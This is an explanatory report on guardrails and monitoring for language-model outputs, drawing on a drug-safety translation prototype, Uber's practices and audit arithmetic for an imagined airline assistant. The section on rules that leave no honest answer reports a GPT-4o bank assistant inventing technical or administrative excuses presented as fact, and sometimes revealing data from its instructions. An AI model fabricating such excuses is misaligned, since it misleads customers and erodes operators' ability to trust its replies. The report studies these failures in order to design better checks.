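*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that combines three checks. The drugmaker GSK receives reports of suspected side effects from many countries, and a language model translated the Japanese ones into English for safety staff. An invented drug name in a translation could cause a false alarm about a medicine or hide a real problem.

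The first check converts each incoming document into a list of numbers and measures how far this is from the lists for reports in the training data. If the distance is large, the document probably isn't a side-effect report, and the system can discard it or send it to a person. In a test on 25 unsuitable texts, mostly Wikipedia articles and made-up case reports, the AUROC for separating them from genuine reports was 0.80. This is useful for sorting but too low for discarding documents automatically, especially since a genuine report of an unusual reaction, which a drug-safety team would particularly want to keep, might also look unlike past reports.

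Another check uses software to search the Japanese source and the English translation for every drug in GSK's own dictionary, matching brand names with generic ones. If a drug appears in only one of the two texts, the case leaves the normal process to be corrected. In a random sample of 20 cases, this caught every drug name that reviewers had marked as invented, but 20 cases are too few to show that misses are rare.

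The name check doesn't recognize misspelled drug names, because they aren't in the dictionary. If the translation spells a drug correctly in one place and wrongly in another, it passes the check because of the correct mention. A matching name also doesn't show that the translation gives the drug its proper role, such as the suspected cause rather than something the patient happened to be taking. The system also matches side effects against a standard medical dictionary. Many side-effect terms went unmatched even in the existing human translations, perhaps because side effects often have everyday names.

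The last check highlights the words where the model's probabilities were most spread out, so that a reviewer can look there first. But translations that experts rated as clinically accurate had higher average uncertainty than inaccurate ones, the opposite of what one would expect. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was overconfident on the cases it got wrong. The check also marks the most uncertain tenth of every text, so a perfect translation gets as many marks as a bad one of the same length. Within a report, the marked words may still be wrong more often than the unmarked ones, but the researchers gave only one example of this.

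The model the guardrails checked also translated poorly. Experts rated only 35% of 210 translations as clinically accurate. About 60% had a wrong drug name or other wrong drug information, and most had a wrong or missing side effect (the paper gives 66% in one place and 71% in another). Newer models would probably translate much better. But even a perfect check for invented names would have missed most of these errors, so people still had to read the reports.

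### Rules that leave no honest answer

Blocking can cause a model to fabricate. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes tests of a GPT-4o bank assistant whose rules left it no way to meet a customer's request. For example, it had to help with a bill but couldn't open the billing record, admit to being an AI or explain its rules. In six of eight long conversations, it invented technical or administrative reasons for the delay and presented them as fact.

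When the assistant could still respond in other ways, such as sending the customer to another department, it did so and invented nothing in 360 replies. Not all of these responses were good, since it sometimes revealed data from its instructions. One assistant, playing a compliance officer, could say "I am not authorised to comment", and it invented nothing until the rules became even stricter.

The researchers deliberately made the test harsh. Under the strictest rules, only a made-up excuse could satisfy every requirement, and earlier instructions had allowed plausible explanations. They tested one older model in conversations of 60 exchanges, which is longer than most real customers would continue. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, but the conflict could easily arise in a real product.

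Regenerating blocked replies can select for excuses. Suppose an airline's guardrail blocks every reply that gives no refund date, and the booking system is down. The assistant may eventually write that "the refund team will finish its weekly review on Friday", and a check against the policy page may find nothing that contradicts it. The airline should therefore make sure that every check allows a reply such as "I can't see your booking at the moment, but an employee can help". Rodríguez and colleagues also propose checking, before the model answers, whether all the rules can be met, and passing the case to a person if they can't, but they haven't tested this.

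In a small trial, the researchers gave the assistant the correct billing data partway through the conversation. The assistant used the data if it hadn't yet invented anything, but ignored it after several invented replies. They ran each variant only once. Still, if the airline's guardrail catches an invented excuse, restarting without the earlier replies may work better than adding a correction to the same conversation.

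### People as the last check

Having employees review every flag quickly becomes expensive. A detector that flags 6.5% of a million outputs a day produces 65,000 flags. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 3,250 hours a day, which requires more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. The airline can afford to review only flags on subjects where errors are costly, which is another reason to set the action by subject.

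Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose the detector catches 160 of 200 wrong drafts, and reviewers approve 30% of the caught drafts because they look plausible. Those 48 wrong answers then reach customers along with the 40 the detector missed, so the miss rate of the whole system is 44% instead of 20%.

Human work can fall far short of a perfect standard. In the drug-safety project, before testing the model, bilingual experts checked 210 existing translations by a human contractor and judged that only 60% captured the original's meaning well enough. For the model's translations, two experts reviewed each case and a senior colleague settled disagreements. This is more careful than using one reviewer, but it at least doubles the work.

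People may also trust a machine's output too readily. The Louisiana lawyer who filed Claude's corrections without reading them had already been warned about the draft. Court cases like this one show that over-reliance happens, but not how often, because they record only the failures. Hakim and colleagues also worry that a reviewer who corrects an invented fact may later remember it as true, so they see value in removing the worst errors before anyone reads the text.

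The airline can measure over-reliance by adding drafts it knows are wrong to the review queue and counting how many are approved. It can also hide the detector's verdict from some reviewers to see whether their decisions change. Uber similarly withholds the guardrail's decision from the stronger model that labels production messages for evaluation.

### Finding out what got through

A log that contains only flagged outputs can reveal false alarms but not missed errors. Suppose employees confirm that 16,000 of a day's 65,000 flags were right. The log would be the same whether the guardrail had missed ten other errors or ten thousand. Pal and colleagues similarly treat block rates as a reason to investigate, not as an error rate. SAFESHIELD logs every decision to pass or block an output, along with the evidence behind it.

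To estimate misses, the airline can grade a random sample of passed outputs. If 4 out of 1,000 are wrong, the estimate for all 935,000 passed outputs is about 3,700 misses. The guardrails caught 16,000 errors, so the estimated miss rate is 19%. The sample is small, so the 95% range is wide, from about 6% to 37%.

A more efficient audit samples replies on risky subjects at a higher rate. Suppose the airline grades one in 100 passed replies about refunds and one in 1,000 of the rest, and finds 3 errors among the refund replies and 2 among the others. Each refund error stands for about 100 errors and each of the others for about 1,000, so the guardrails missed an estimated 300 + 2,000 = 2,300 errors. As in testing before release, the graders need access to the booking system as well as the policy page.

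Errors found through complaints and flags make good new tests, but the airline shouldn't simply add them to the calibration set, because that set has to resemble ordinary use. Randomly audited outputs can go in the set, provided the sample includes flagged drafts as well as passed ones. If the audit sampled some subjects more heavily, the airline has to weight the outputs to correct for that.

Uber tests each change to its rules on different examples from those that prompted it, and keeps near-copies of a message on the same side of the split. Pal and colleagues tried this on a benchmark of mostly synthetic messages. Over two rounds of revision, each tested on messages that hadn't been used to make it, the share of forbidden messages that the guardrail allowed fell from 11.5% to 5.1% and then to 2.7%. All the messages came from the same generating process, so this shows improvement on new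 instances more than on new kinds of error.

At Uber, a person must review and approve a revised rule before it runs on real traffic. The rule starts in "shadow mode", in which the software records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. It then takes effect for only part of the traffic. If it does worse than the old rule, the old one stays in force.

The airline also has to watch for drift, a gradual change in the questions it receives or in the assistant's answers. Audits detect drift slowly, because even if errors per 1,000 audited replies rise from 4 one month to 12 the next, the difference could still be chance. The flag rate can reflect a change within hours. So can a measure of how much new questions differ from past ones, similar to Hakim and colleagues' document check. But neither measures whether the answers have become worse. A jump in flags during a strike might mean more errors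 or only more unusual questions, and the airline can find out which by grading a fresh random sample of that day's replies.
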